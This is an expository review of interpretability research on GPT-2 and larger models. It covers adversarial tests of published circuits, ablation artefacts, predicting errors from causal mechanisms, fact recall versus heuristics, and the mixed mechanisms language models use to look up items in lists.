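*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits to find the prompts on which they do worst. Two were the IOI and docstring circuits, and the third was for a task called greater-than. In this task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", and any two-digit number above 94 is acceptable.

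For each task, the researchers paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, making a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the ordinary prompt while the connections outside it carried activity from the replacement prompt. They then computed the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, and examined the highest values instead of the mean.

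Mixing the prompts freely is a harsher test than those the circuits originally passed. In the original IOI data, for example, a prompt and its replacement mention the same place and object and differ only in the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the harsher test is fair because the three-step IOI algorithm doesn't depend on the place or the object. They ran a second test with matched pairs.

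| Task | Replacement prompts | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

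Matching the prompts lowers the average for IOI by almost 90% but leaves a long tail. The worst matched pair is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

### How many samples the tail needs

A percentile measured on a sample can be lower than the true one, which would make a circuit look safer than it is. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a formula for how likely this is. Suppose a researcher draws $n$ independent pairs, sorts their divergences from lowest to highest, and wants an upper bound on the true percentile $x_p$, with $p$ written as a fraction. The value a fraction $p$ of the way up the list would be too low about half the time. The researcher therefore goes a little further up, by a slack $\epsilon$, and takes the value in place $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$ as the estimate $\hat{x}_p$. This estimate is too low only if at least that many draws fall below the true percentile,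 and each draw does so with probability $p$. It follows that

$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n,\, p\big),$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}$ is the cumulative binomial distribution.

1,049 samples are enough to estimate the 99th percentile with 95% confidence and a slack of 0.005. The estimate is the sixth-highest value. It can be too low only if five or fewer of the samples come from the worst 1% of cases. On average about 10.5 do, and the chance of getting five or fewer is just under 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder bound, would require 59,915 samples for the same guarantee.

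The formula requires independent draws, but the million mixed pairs reuse the same 2,000 prompts. If the pairs count as only 1,000 independent samples, the confidence for the same percentile and slack is 93.4%. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution the researchers sampled, and the IOI prompts here contain only eight objects. Nor does the guarantee limit how badly the circuit does in the worst 1% of cases. Ruling out a worse case requires a proof that covers every input.

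### Where the three circuits go wrong

The worst IOI pair combines "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with a replacement sentence about Samuel, Adam and Daniel. GPT-2 small predicts "Tiffany", while the circuit's three highest-scoring words are "them", "the" and "Daniel". In eight of the ten worst pairs, the circuit's top prediction is "them". The circuit is meant to explain only how the model picks between two names once it is going to output a name, so these failures fall partly outside its scope.

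The divergences in this test may be unreliable. In the other two of the ten worst pairs, the circuit's top answer matches the model's, which is hard to reconcile with a divergence above 13.

The matched test has neither problem, and its result is more damaging even though the numbers are smaller. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list ten of the worst pairs, and in all of them the model gives the right name while the circuit gives the subject's. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, the prompt ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to", and the circuit scores "Jacob" more than six logits above any other word. The circuit fails at the one choice it is meant to explain, on sentences from the original templates that the model handles easily.

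Many of the worst prompts involve romantic objects. A kiss or a necklace appears in six of the ten worst mixed pairs, and a kiss, necklace or ring appears in eight of the ten listed matched pairs. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the prompts by object, the circuit did especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace" at the high percentiles. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences and become active when a romantic object appears.

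This remains a guess, since they did not trace any such parts. Romance cannot be the whole explanation, because the remaining pairs in both lists, including the worst one, involve basketballs. Gender may also matter, since in all ten of the worst mixed pairs a man gives something to a woman and the replacement sentence contains only men's names. The broader claim that the object matters has better support, because Zhang and colleagues later changed the circuit's answers by substituting "snack" for the original object in the activity that added heads copied.

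Seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst mixed pairs share one replacement prompt, a function whose arguments include "file". In all seven, the circuit's top answer is "file", which does not appear in the ordinary prompt. Components outside the circuit must therefore be able to push particular argument names into the output. Across the whole sample, however, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso could not confirm any general pattern that separates the bad docstring prompts from the rest.

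The greater-than circuit holds up much better. Even in its ten worst mixed pairs, its top answer always matches the model's. A researcher could also have predicted these worst cases. They pair a late year such as 1694, which leaves only five acceptable endings, with a replacement year ending in 01, which allows nearly every ending. Any activity that leaks in from the replacement spreads probability over many endings that the model has ruled out, so the divergence is largest where the two sets of acceptable endings differ most.

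With matched prompts, the circuit and the model still disagree slightly, but in a different way. After "The sanctions lasted from the year 1520 to 15", the model's top endings are 30, 25 and 40, and the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. The circuit doesn't reproduce the model's bias toward round numbers, but its answers are still acceptable, which is easier to achieve on this task because many answers count as right. GPT-2 small always gets the greater-than task right, so the result provides no evidence about how the circuit would handle errors.

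### A single word that changes the failure rate

The object in an IOI sentence can also affect whether the model itself succeeds. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, May 2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with eight possible objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

The researchers looked for internal signs of failure using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept. Of the 24,576 features in the residual stream at layer 8, number 17,491 best separated failures from successes. An automatic labelling system had described it as relating to cryptographic keys. Its average activity was about 56 times higher on failed prompts than on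 successful ones.

This suggests a neat story in which the model confuses door keys with encryption keys, and the confusion disrupts its handling of the names. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered that story and then tested it with three controls:

- They removed the feature from the residual stream at every position. If it caused the failures, accuracy on the 45 prompts should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one prompt.
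- They trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the 100 best features, and another from the raw activity of the same layer. Each classifier's score was its AUC, the chance that it rates a random failure as riskier than a random success. The features reached 0.927 and the raw activity 0.929, so the features added no predictive power.
- They repeated the study with five random seeds. The failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one of the five runs.

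The feature was active on all 45 prompts containing the phrase, of which the model failed 42 and got 3 right. In effect, it detected the word "keys" whether or not the model failed. The controls do not rule out a cause involving several features at once or an earlier layer.

The overall failure rate in this study, about 20%, is far above the 0.9% that Zhang and colleagues measured for the same model. Most of the difference probably comes from scoring. Zhang and colleagues counted only the prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name, while the audit counted every prompt on which the model's actual continuation didn't begin with the right name. The right name gets only about half of the probability on average, so another word can easily come first even when the wrong name is unlikely.

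Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi do not report which words the model produced instead of the name on the prompts with "the keys". It may have mostly continued with "the", since "John gave the keys to the landlord" is a natural sentence. In that case, the published circuit's account of how the model chooses between two names could still be correct. Comparing the two names' scores on these prompts would help settle the question. The audit ran only the model, not the circuit.

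### Repeating the other name

A more deliberate test is to use the explanation to design prompts that the model should get wrong. The IOI algorithm removes any name that appears twice, so it has no name left to output if both do. Wang and colleagues tested this in their original study of the circuit by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something to Mary. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on ordinary prompts, and the average logit difference between the right and wrong names fell from 3.55 to 1.23.

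The longer text might have caused errors for other reasons, so Wang and colleagues also tried adding the same kinds of sentence about John, the subject. With this change the model did slightly better than usual, preferring the wrong name only 0.4% of the time. The explanation correctly predicted which of two similar changes would hurt performance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found the adversarial prompts without knowing the circuit. The algorithm also does not explain why the model still preferred the right name on more than three quarters of those prompts.

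Wang and colleagues did not run the circuit on these passages. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, did so on similar ones. Their DoubleIO prompts add "Mary was happy" to the sentence about the store, so that the indirect object appears twice before John gives the drink. Their TripleIO prompts mention it three times by also adding "Mary sat on a bench". They generated 200 prompts of each type and measured average logit differences for the model and for the published circuit under mean ablation:

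| | Ordinary IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Published circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Circuit divided by model | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

GPT-2 small becomes less certain as the indirect object appears more often, though on DoubleIO its average preference for the right name still corresponds to a probability of about 89% in a choice between the two names. The circuit is hardly affected, and on TripleIO its preference for the right name is more than two and a half times as strong as the model's. Because the circuit was proposed as an explanation of GPT-2 small, this difference counts against it, even though it solves the new prompts very well.

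### How ablation can supply the answer

Nainani and colleagues found that the circuit succeeds because of how researchers run it. They called the effect *S2 hacking*, where "S2" is the second mention of the subject, here the second "John".

In the full model, the heads that detect repetition (the duplicate-token and induction heads) respond to both names in a DoubleIO prompt. They send one signal from the second "John" and another from the second "Mary" to the S-inhibition heads at the last word. The first signal steers the name movers away from "John", which helps, and the second steers them away from "Mary", which hurts. The two signals partly cancel, so the model is less certain than usual.

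The published circuit contains the repetition-detecting heads only at the second mention of the subject. On ordinary IOI prompts that is the only place where a name recurs, so the researchers who found the circuit had no reason to include these heads at other words. When researchers run the circuit on a DoubleIO prompt, they replace everything outside it with average activations, including the signal from the second "Mary". This leaves only the signal about "John", so the name movers attend to "Mary".

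The researchers must label one name as the subject before they can decide which activity to keep, so the circuit does not have to determine which repeated name to avoid. On ordinary prompts, the label adds no information because only the subject's name is repeated.

To check this account, Nainani and colleagues compared how strongly each head attends to the word that leads to the right answer and to the word that leads to the wrong one. For one S-inhibition head (head 6 in layer 8), the ratio is close to 1 in the full model and above 2 in the circuit. The distortion begins in a duplicate-token head in layer 3 and passes through two induction heads in layer 5. Two other S-inhibition heads already strongly favour the subject in the full model, which partly explains why GPT-2 small usually still gets these prompts right.

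### The same heads, but a different computation

Nainani and colleagues then asked how the full model handles the new prompts. They added connections from different words back to the published circuit and measured which ones brought it closest to the full model. For DoubleIO, connections from the second mention of the indirect object worked best, adding 10 edges to the original 110. For TripleIO, connections from the second and third mentions together worked best, adding 20. The added connections brought the circuits closer to the model by making them worse at the task. The enlarged circuits had logit differences of 1.621 and 0.974, or 77% and 79% of the model's.

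Both new circuits contain all 26 heads of the original, and the edge overlap is 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well and that the model reuses its parts. The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because a circuit built by adding 10 edges to 110 necessarily shares 92% of its edges with the original. A separate search over every head in the model, using the same patching method as the original study, provides better evidence. It found the same name movers and S-inhibition heads, and no new head with a comparable direct effect.

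The same study also supports a less favourable reading. With its original connections, the circuit does not reproduce how strongly the model prefers each name, because it lacks the connections that make the new prompts difficult. The three-step algorithm fails more completely, since it would remove both names.

Both readings can be right. The list of heads still applies to the new prompts, but the account of what those heads compute does not, because the model has to choose between two repeated names and the original description has no rule for that choice. The choice depends partly on the order of the names. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on DoubleIO is 2.829 when the indirect object comes first and 1.199 when the subject comes first. Nainani and colleagues link this to a previous-token head in layer 2, which responds about twice as strongly to whichever name appears first, but they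 leave the details to future work.

Testing the circuit on any number of ordinary IOI prompts would not have exposed the gap, because the missing connections do nothing useful until the second name appears again.

### Circuits that carry over to new sentences

Some circuits hold up quite well when the wording changes. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) covers grammatical agreement, the rule by which "the key to the cabinets" takes "is" and not "are". The main test changes the circuit's activity to reverse the model's preference between singular and plural verbs, and measures how far the preference moves towards the value it naturally has in the opposite case. It moved 83% of the way on the basic sentences, 82% with 13 held-out subjects, and 85% with 36 held-out verb pairs.

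The circuit also applied to every altered version of the sentence template except one, in which an adverb follows the distracting noun ("cabinets" in the example). Inserting activity from other templates into the simplest sentences worked, but the reverse did not. Successful transfer in one direction is therefore not enough to show that two kinds of sentence fully share a mechanism.

IOI circuits can transfer less well to other inputs, depending on the template researchers use to find them. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit found on two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on three-person ones. The first score is close to zero, so the circuit explained little even on the two-person sentences.

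Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, finds that models applying a consistent circuit across inputs are more likely to generalise to longer problems and to new combinations of familiar parts. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about arithmetic problems in different formats.

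### Predicting errors from a known mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence that a mechanism found on familiar prompts remains informative on unfamiliar ones. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger model than GPT-2 small, would answer an unfamiliar prompt correctly. They did this by checking whether the model was using the mechanism behind its correct answers on familiar prompts.

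A *causal model* is a small algorithm, written as variables and rules, that researchers propose as a description of what the network computes. For IOI, the central variable is whether the name to output came first or second in the sentence. An *interchange intervention* tests a variable by setting it to the value it takes on another input, in both the network and the causal model, and comparing their outputs. Suppose the correct output for one sentence is "Alice", the name that comes first in it, and the correct output for another sentence is the name that comes second. Copying the value "second" into the run on Alice's sentence should make the network output the second name in Alice's sentence. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these tests on which the network and the causal model give the same output.

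The variable need not correspond to a single head or neuron, so Huang and colleagues use gradient descent to find a set of directions in the residual stream that carries it. If the rows of $Q$ are these directions, and $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{src}}$ are the activity on the two prompts, the intervention produces

$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{src}}.$$

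This replaces only the part of the activity that carries the variable. They fit $Q$ on prompts the model answers correctly.

To assess a new prompt, their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, copies the variable from that prompt into runs on $k$ familiar prompts that the model got right. It then counts how often the outputs are what the causal model predicts:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{network's output}_i = \text{causal model's output}_i\big].$$

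A low score means the new prompt did not produce a usable value of the variable, so the method predicts an error. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, unlike a classifier trained to recognise mistakes.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. For each task, they chose two changes that lowered accuracy but left the required algorithm the same. They compared the method with the model's own confidence and with classifiers trained on internal activity. The table gives the AUC, this time for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. It shows only the best of several variants for confidence and for counterfactual simulation.

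| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Classifier on last word | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Checking a price range, different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Naming a city's country, Japanese template | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Multiple choice, misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
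| Refusing Harry Potter questions, new wording | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |
| Refusing Harry Potter questions, longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. On familiar prompts its advantage was much smaller, and a classifier on the last word sometimes did better. Many internal signals predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but few still did after a change, and those were mostly the ones that affected the model's answers.

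Another experiment on naming countries varied how unusual the prompt was. Each prompt began with two worked examples from a single country. The model was right 89% of the time when that country was Vietnam and 72% when it was Suriname. The AUC of the best confidence score fell from 0.933 with Vietnam to 0.739 with Suriname, while the AUC of counterfactual simulation barely changed, from 0.932 to 0.931.

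These results are good evidence that a mechanism found on easy prompts can still be informative on harder ones, but they do not show that it explains the model's errors. A low score indicates that the usual mechanism has broken down, but does not identify what produced the wrong answer. The results are therefore compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose IOI circuits accounted for most of GPT-2 small's correct answers but few of its mistakes.

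The near-perfect IOI score also needs qualification. Huang and colleagues take the expected position of the name either from the prompt or from the model's answer. Taking it from the prompt amounts to already knowing the right answer. If they take it from the model's answer, the test cannot detect cases where the model computes the wrong position and answers accordingly. They also discarded answers that were not names, so their IOI test leaves out the kind of failure that may explain GPT-2 small's trouble with "the keys".

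The method needs a good causal model. For the multiple-choice questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law, the only shared mechanism available was the one for selecting an option, and on familiar questions the method did slightly worse than using the model's confidence. Some representations in early layers had high interchange intervention accuracy but still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

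## Does a model change its mechanism from one input to another?

Huang and colleagues assumed that one mechanism produces a model's correct answers to familiar prompts. A model may have several ways of reaching the right answer, though it is natural to assume only one when all the prompts follow one template. If there are several, a researcher who averages over correct answers could describe a mechanism that operates on only some of them.

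A model with several mechanisms for a task could combine them in different ways. Write $s_k(a, x)$ for the support that mechanism $k$ gives to answer $a$ on input $x$, and $w_k(x)$ for the weight of that mechanism on that input. The model's score for the answer is then roughly

$$\text{score}(a, x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, s_k(a, x).$$

In a *sharp switch*, one mechanism has nearly all the weight on any given input, and another takes over when the input crosses some boundary, such as a list length of ten items. In a *graded mixture*, several mechanisms have substantial weight at once, and their weights change gradually from input to input. An explanation has to describe each mechanism in both cases. It also has to state where the boundary lies for a switch, and give the weights for a mixture, because no single mechanism in a mixture predicts the answer.

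### Recalling a fact or guessing it

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may be recalling a stored fact about the author or relying on her Swedish-looking name. The answer is correct either way. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out that influential earlier studies of factual recall, led by Kevin Meng and Mor Geva, did not separate these cases. The researchers selected prompts that the model completed correctly and assumed that it had recalled the fact.

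Saynova and colleagues developed PRISM, a procedure for building test sets that keep four kinds of prediction apart. It sorts predictions by three criteria: whether the model is completing a fact at all, whether it is confident, and whether it could be relying on a superficial cue. Because models differ in what they know, each one needs its own test sets. The researchers built them for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. These are the sets for GPT-2 XL:

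| Kind of prediction | Completes a fact | Confident | Free of superficial cues | Example | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | No | | | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Yes | No | | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" | 3,282 |
| Heuristics | Yes | Yes | No | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" → "Canada" | 8,352 |
| Exact recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | 1,322 |

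A prediction counted as completing a fact if it was the right type of thing, such as a place when the prompt asked for a birthplace. To measure confidence, the researchers phrased each query in several ways and looked at the model's top three predictions for each phrasing. A prediction that appeared for at least five phrasings counted as confident, and one that appeared for only one counted as a guess.

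Three filters detect superficial cues. The first checks for overlap between the answer and the name, as when GPT-2 XL predicts that "Olre Hellspirit" is from "Hell". The second prompts the model for the country or city where a person's name is common, and flags the original answer if it is among the top ten replies. The third replaces the name with a word like "He" or "It" and flags the answer if it is still among the model's top ten predictions. This last filter flags "Canada", because GPT-2 XL readily predicts it for anyone's citizenship.

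Since the filters can miss cues, the researchers also controlled what the model could have memorised. For the heuristics set, they used invented names, which the model can't have stored anything about. For the exact recall set, they kept only correct predictions about subjects with more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views, a proxy for how often a subject occurs in training data.

### What differs inside the model

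Saynova and colleagues compared the four kinds of prediction with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's name, which lowers the probability of the original prediction, and then restored the model's intact activity at one word and layer at a time. If $P$ is the probability of the original prediction, the effect of restoring one place is

$$\frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noised}}}{|P_{\text{intact}} - P_{\text{noised}}|},$$

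capped between −1 and 1. Dividing by the total loss prevents a few high-probability predictions from dominating the average.

They also used *attention knockout*, which prevents the last word from attending to chosen earlier words over a range of layers. If this makes the prediction less probable, the model was using information from those words. The table summarises both tests for GPT-2 XL.

| Kind of prediction | Where restoring activity helps most | Probability lost without the subject | Probability lost without the other early words |
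|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle MLP layers, last token of the subject | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guesswork | Late layers, last word | 40% | 50% |
| Generic text | Late layers, last word | 7% | 50% |
| Heuristics | No single place | Almost none | 20% |

Exact recall is the only one of the four with a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues had found the same peak in their correct predictions and concluded that these layers store facts. The PRISM results support that conclusion for facts the model has probably memorised, but not for confident answers in general. For heuristics, the answer seems to emerge in MLP layers at the last word.

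Even the heuristics set combines more than one process. Blocking attention to the name made GPT-2 XL's prediction more probable when the model relied on the wording of the prompt, but slightly less probable when it relied on the look of the name.

Averaging can hide these differences. Saynova and colleagues pooled 330 samples of exact recall, 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork, and the average again peaked in the middle MLP layers at the subject. A researcher who saw only this average would conclude that the model was retrieving stored facts, although about two thirds of the samples did not show that pattern. The recall samples had the largest effect on the average, possibly because the model was more confident on them.

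### How many "known facts" does the model recall?

Meng and colleagues used 1,209 correct predictions from CounterFact, a dataset that many later studies of factual recall also used. Saynova and colleagues ran their filters on these samples and found 510 on which GPT-2 XL may have relied on heuristics. The possible cue was the wording of the prompt in 335 of them, a person's name in 155, and both in 20. Only about 478 of the 1,209 samples (40%) had a popular subject and no detected cue.

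Some of the prompts lead the model to the same answer regardless of the subject. GPT-2 XL completes "plays the sport of ice" with "hockey" whoever the athlete is, and "is affiliated with the religion of" with "Islam" in every case the researchers found. For 22 samples, adding noise to the subject's name made the "recalled" answer more probable, and the filters had flagged 18 of these for prompt bias. Eight prompts contained the word "not", so the completion counted as correct stated the opposite of the fact.

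The figure of 510 is still uncertain. A filter shows only that a cue was available, and a model that has stored a person's nationality may also be able to guess it from the name, so some of the 510 are probably cases of genuine recall. The filters also miss cues. They flagged only about half of the 365 samples whose subjects were too obscure for the model to have memorised reliably. The researchers also couldn't identify guesses, because CounterFact has only one phrasing per fact.

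The internal comparison has a different weakness. It did not compare two groups of correct answers that differed only in how the model reached them. Invented people have no nationality, so the predictions in the heuristics set are neither right nor wrong, and many of the guesses are wrong. Fame and confidence also varied between the groups, and the causal-tracing results changed when the researchers used low-probability predictions. But a correct answer with a flagged cue, such as "hockey", has an obvious explanation that does not require the model to recall anything about the subject. Overall, the evidence makes it very likely that correct answers to factual prompts have different causes.

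Whether the model switches sharply between these causes is less clear. PRISM includes only clear cases and averages its results over each group. A small classifier could identify the kind of prediction from causal-tracing results for 73% of held-out GPT-2 XL samples, where chance is 25%. It identified 91% of the generic text but only 55% of the guesses, mostly mistaking the rest for heuristics or generic text. The groups therefore differ internally, but they overlap. This pattern could come from a mixture of causes, or from a sharp switch if the selection criteria sometimes put samples in the wrong group.

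### Three ways to find an item in a list

Researchers can tell a switch from a mixture more easily when each mechanism predicts a different answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed such a test for a common task, in which a model reads a list of paired items and then answers a question about one pair. The test uses interchange interventions between two prompts, which in their example contain these lists:

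| Position | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The right answers are "tea" for the first prompt and "pie" for the second. By the last word of the second prompt, the model has worked out what to look for but has not yet retrieved the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the residual stream at that moment into the run on the first prompt. The answer then depends on how the model represents what it is looking for:

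- The *positional* mechanism represents the place in the list. Ann is second in the second prompt, so the model looks up the second pair of the first prompt and answers "jam".
- The *lexical* mechanism represents the word in the question. The model looks for Ann in the first prompt and answers "ale".
- The *reflexive* mechanism represents a pointer to the answer itself, "pie". The model finds "pie" in the first prompt and answers with it.

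If the copied activity had no effect, the model would still answer "tea". One intervention therefore distinguishes the three mechanisms, even though all three would give the same answer on an ordinary prompt.

Models need the reflexive mechanism for some questions because a transformer can attend only to earlier words. When it reads "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it hasn't yet seen "tea", so it can't store "tea" at Tim's position. The lexical mechanism therefore doesn't work for the question "Who loves tea?", because a search for "tea" would find no match at Tim's position. But the model can store a pointer back to Tim when it reads "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves this pointer and follows it to the name.

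The copied activity might have contained the answer "pie" itself rather than a pointer to it, and the two are hard to distinguish. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the answer in the second prompt to "cod", which does not occur in the first. A finished answer would have made the model say "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have had nothing to match there. The model did not say "cod" in this test, but it did when they copied the activity one layer later, after retrieval had begun.

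### From three pairs to twenty

Earlier researchers had concluded that models find items by position. Their best evidence came from lists of two or three pairs, and the positional account matched the models' behaviour less well in lists of seven. Short lists are an unusually favourable test for this account because they have at most one middle item.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20 groups. In Gemma-2 2B, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a group in the middle of a list of 20, the model gave the answer from that group only about 20% of the time. The mechanism's reliability in the middle declined gradually as the list grew from 3 groups to 20.

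The 20% figure understates the influence of position. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions exactly but came from groups close to the position that the researchers had copied in. The model apparently still represents the approximate position, such as "around the ninth group", but can't identify the exact one. A linear classifier trained on the model's internal activity likewise confused positions in the middle, though it easily separated the first and last.

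The other two mechanisms, lexical and reflexive, give sharper signals, and the model relies on them more there. Which of them matters more depends on what the question asks for. In groups of three items, such as a musician, a style and an instrument, the model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first item, mainly on the lexical mechanism when it was the last, and on both when it was the middle one.

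Longer lists also make longer prompts, so length could have caused the change. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences to shorter lists until they were as long as a list of twenty groups. The results stayed close to those without filler, so the number of groups matters more than the number of words. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical mechanism weakened, and almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list apart from the first group. They suggest that this could explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

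The positional account therefore explains only part of the task it was meant to explain. It describes the model well on short lists and at the beginning and end of longer ones.

### A combined model of the three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a causal model that contains all three mechanisms, using a general method for combining causal models. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The combined model gives the candidate answer in group $i$ the score

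$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbb{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbb{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single group, by an amount that depends on where that group is in the list. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also supports neighbouring groups. Its width $\sigma$ depends on the position:

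$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\tfrac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\tfrac{i_P}{n} + \gamma,$$

where $n$ is the number of groups. For a list of twenty, this gives 44 adjustable numbers: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, one positional weight, and the three coefficients of the width.

To fit them, the researchers ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 possible combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and averaged the model's probabilities for each combination. They used 70% of the combinations for fitting and divided the rest equally between validation and testing. The score is the Jensen–Shannon similarity,

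$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) - \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the predicted and actual distributions. With logarithms to base 2, the similarity runs from 0 for distributions with no overlap to 1 for identical ones. These are the results for Gemma-2 2B on questions about musicians, styles and instruments:

| Causal model | Answer is first in its group | Answer is second | Answer is third |
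|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Lexical only | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Reflexive only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
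| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The combined model averages 0.95, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe as 95% agreement. This score measures how similar the probabilities are, not how many individual answers the combined model predicts correctly. The earlier account, in which the language model looks up an exact position, averages 0.44. That is worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability, because an exact prediction scores poorly when the language model spreads its probability over several groups. A prediction that puts all its probability on one group scores 0.44 if the language model gives that group about 24%.

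Much of the improvement comes from replacing the exact position with a bell curve. Position alone then scores between 0.69 and 0.84, so the earlier account was wrong partly because it treated position as exact. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are still necessary, although the reflexive one adds almost nothing when the answer is the last item in its group, and the lexical one adds almost nothing when the answer is the first.

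These results are strong evidence for a graded mixture, in which all three mechanisms contribute to the same answer and their influence changes smoothly along the list. In some cases, though, the model relied only on the positional mechanism, which is imprecise. This happened when the researchers copied in a search for a name or an answer that did not occur in the first prompt, so the lexical or reflexive mechanism had no match.

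The combined model adds the three contributions together and so leaves out the interactions that Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed between them. For instance, the lexical signal grew stronger when it pointed close to the positional one and weaker when it pointed close to the reflexive one. The combined model also predicts averages over 150 interventions, so its score does not show how well it would predict a single prompt. The test puts the mechanisms in conflict, whereas on an ordinary prompt they agree. When the researchers made the positional signal agree with the stronger of the other two, Gemma consistently chose the group both signals pointed to.

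The basic pattern appeared in nine language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and only Gemma-2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B did all ten. The researchers fitted the combined model to these two language models on two tasks, and it scored between 0.92 and 0.96 in every case. So the evidence that language models use all three mechanisms is broader than the evidence for the combined model.

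### The mix depends on the model

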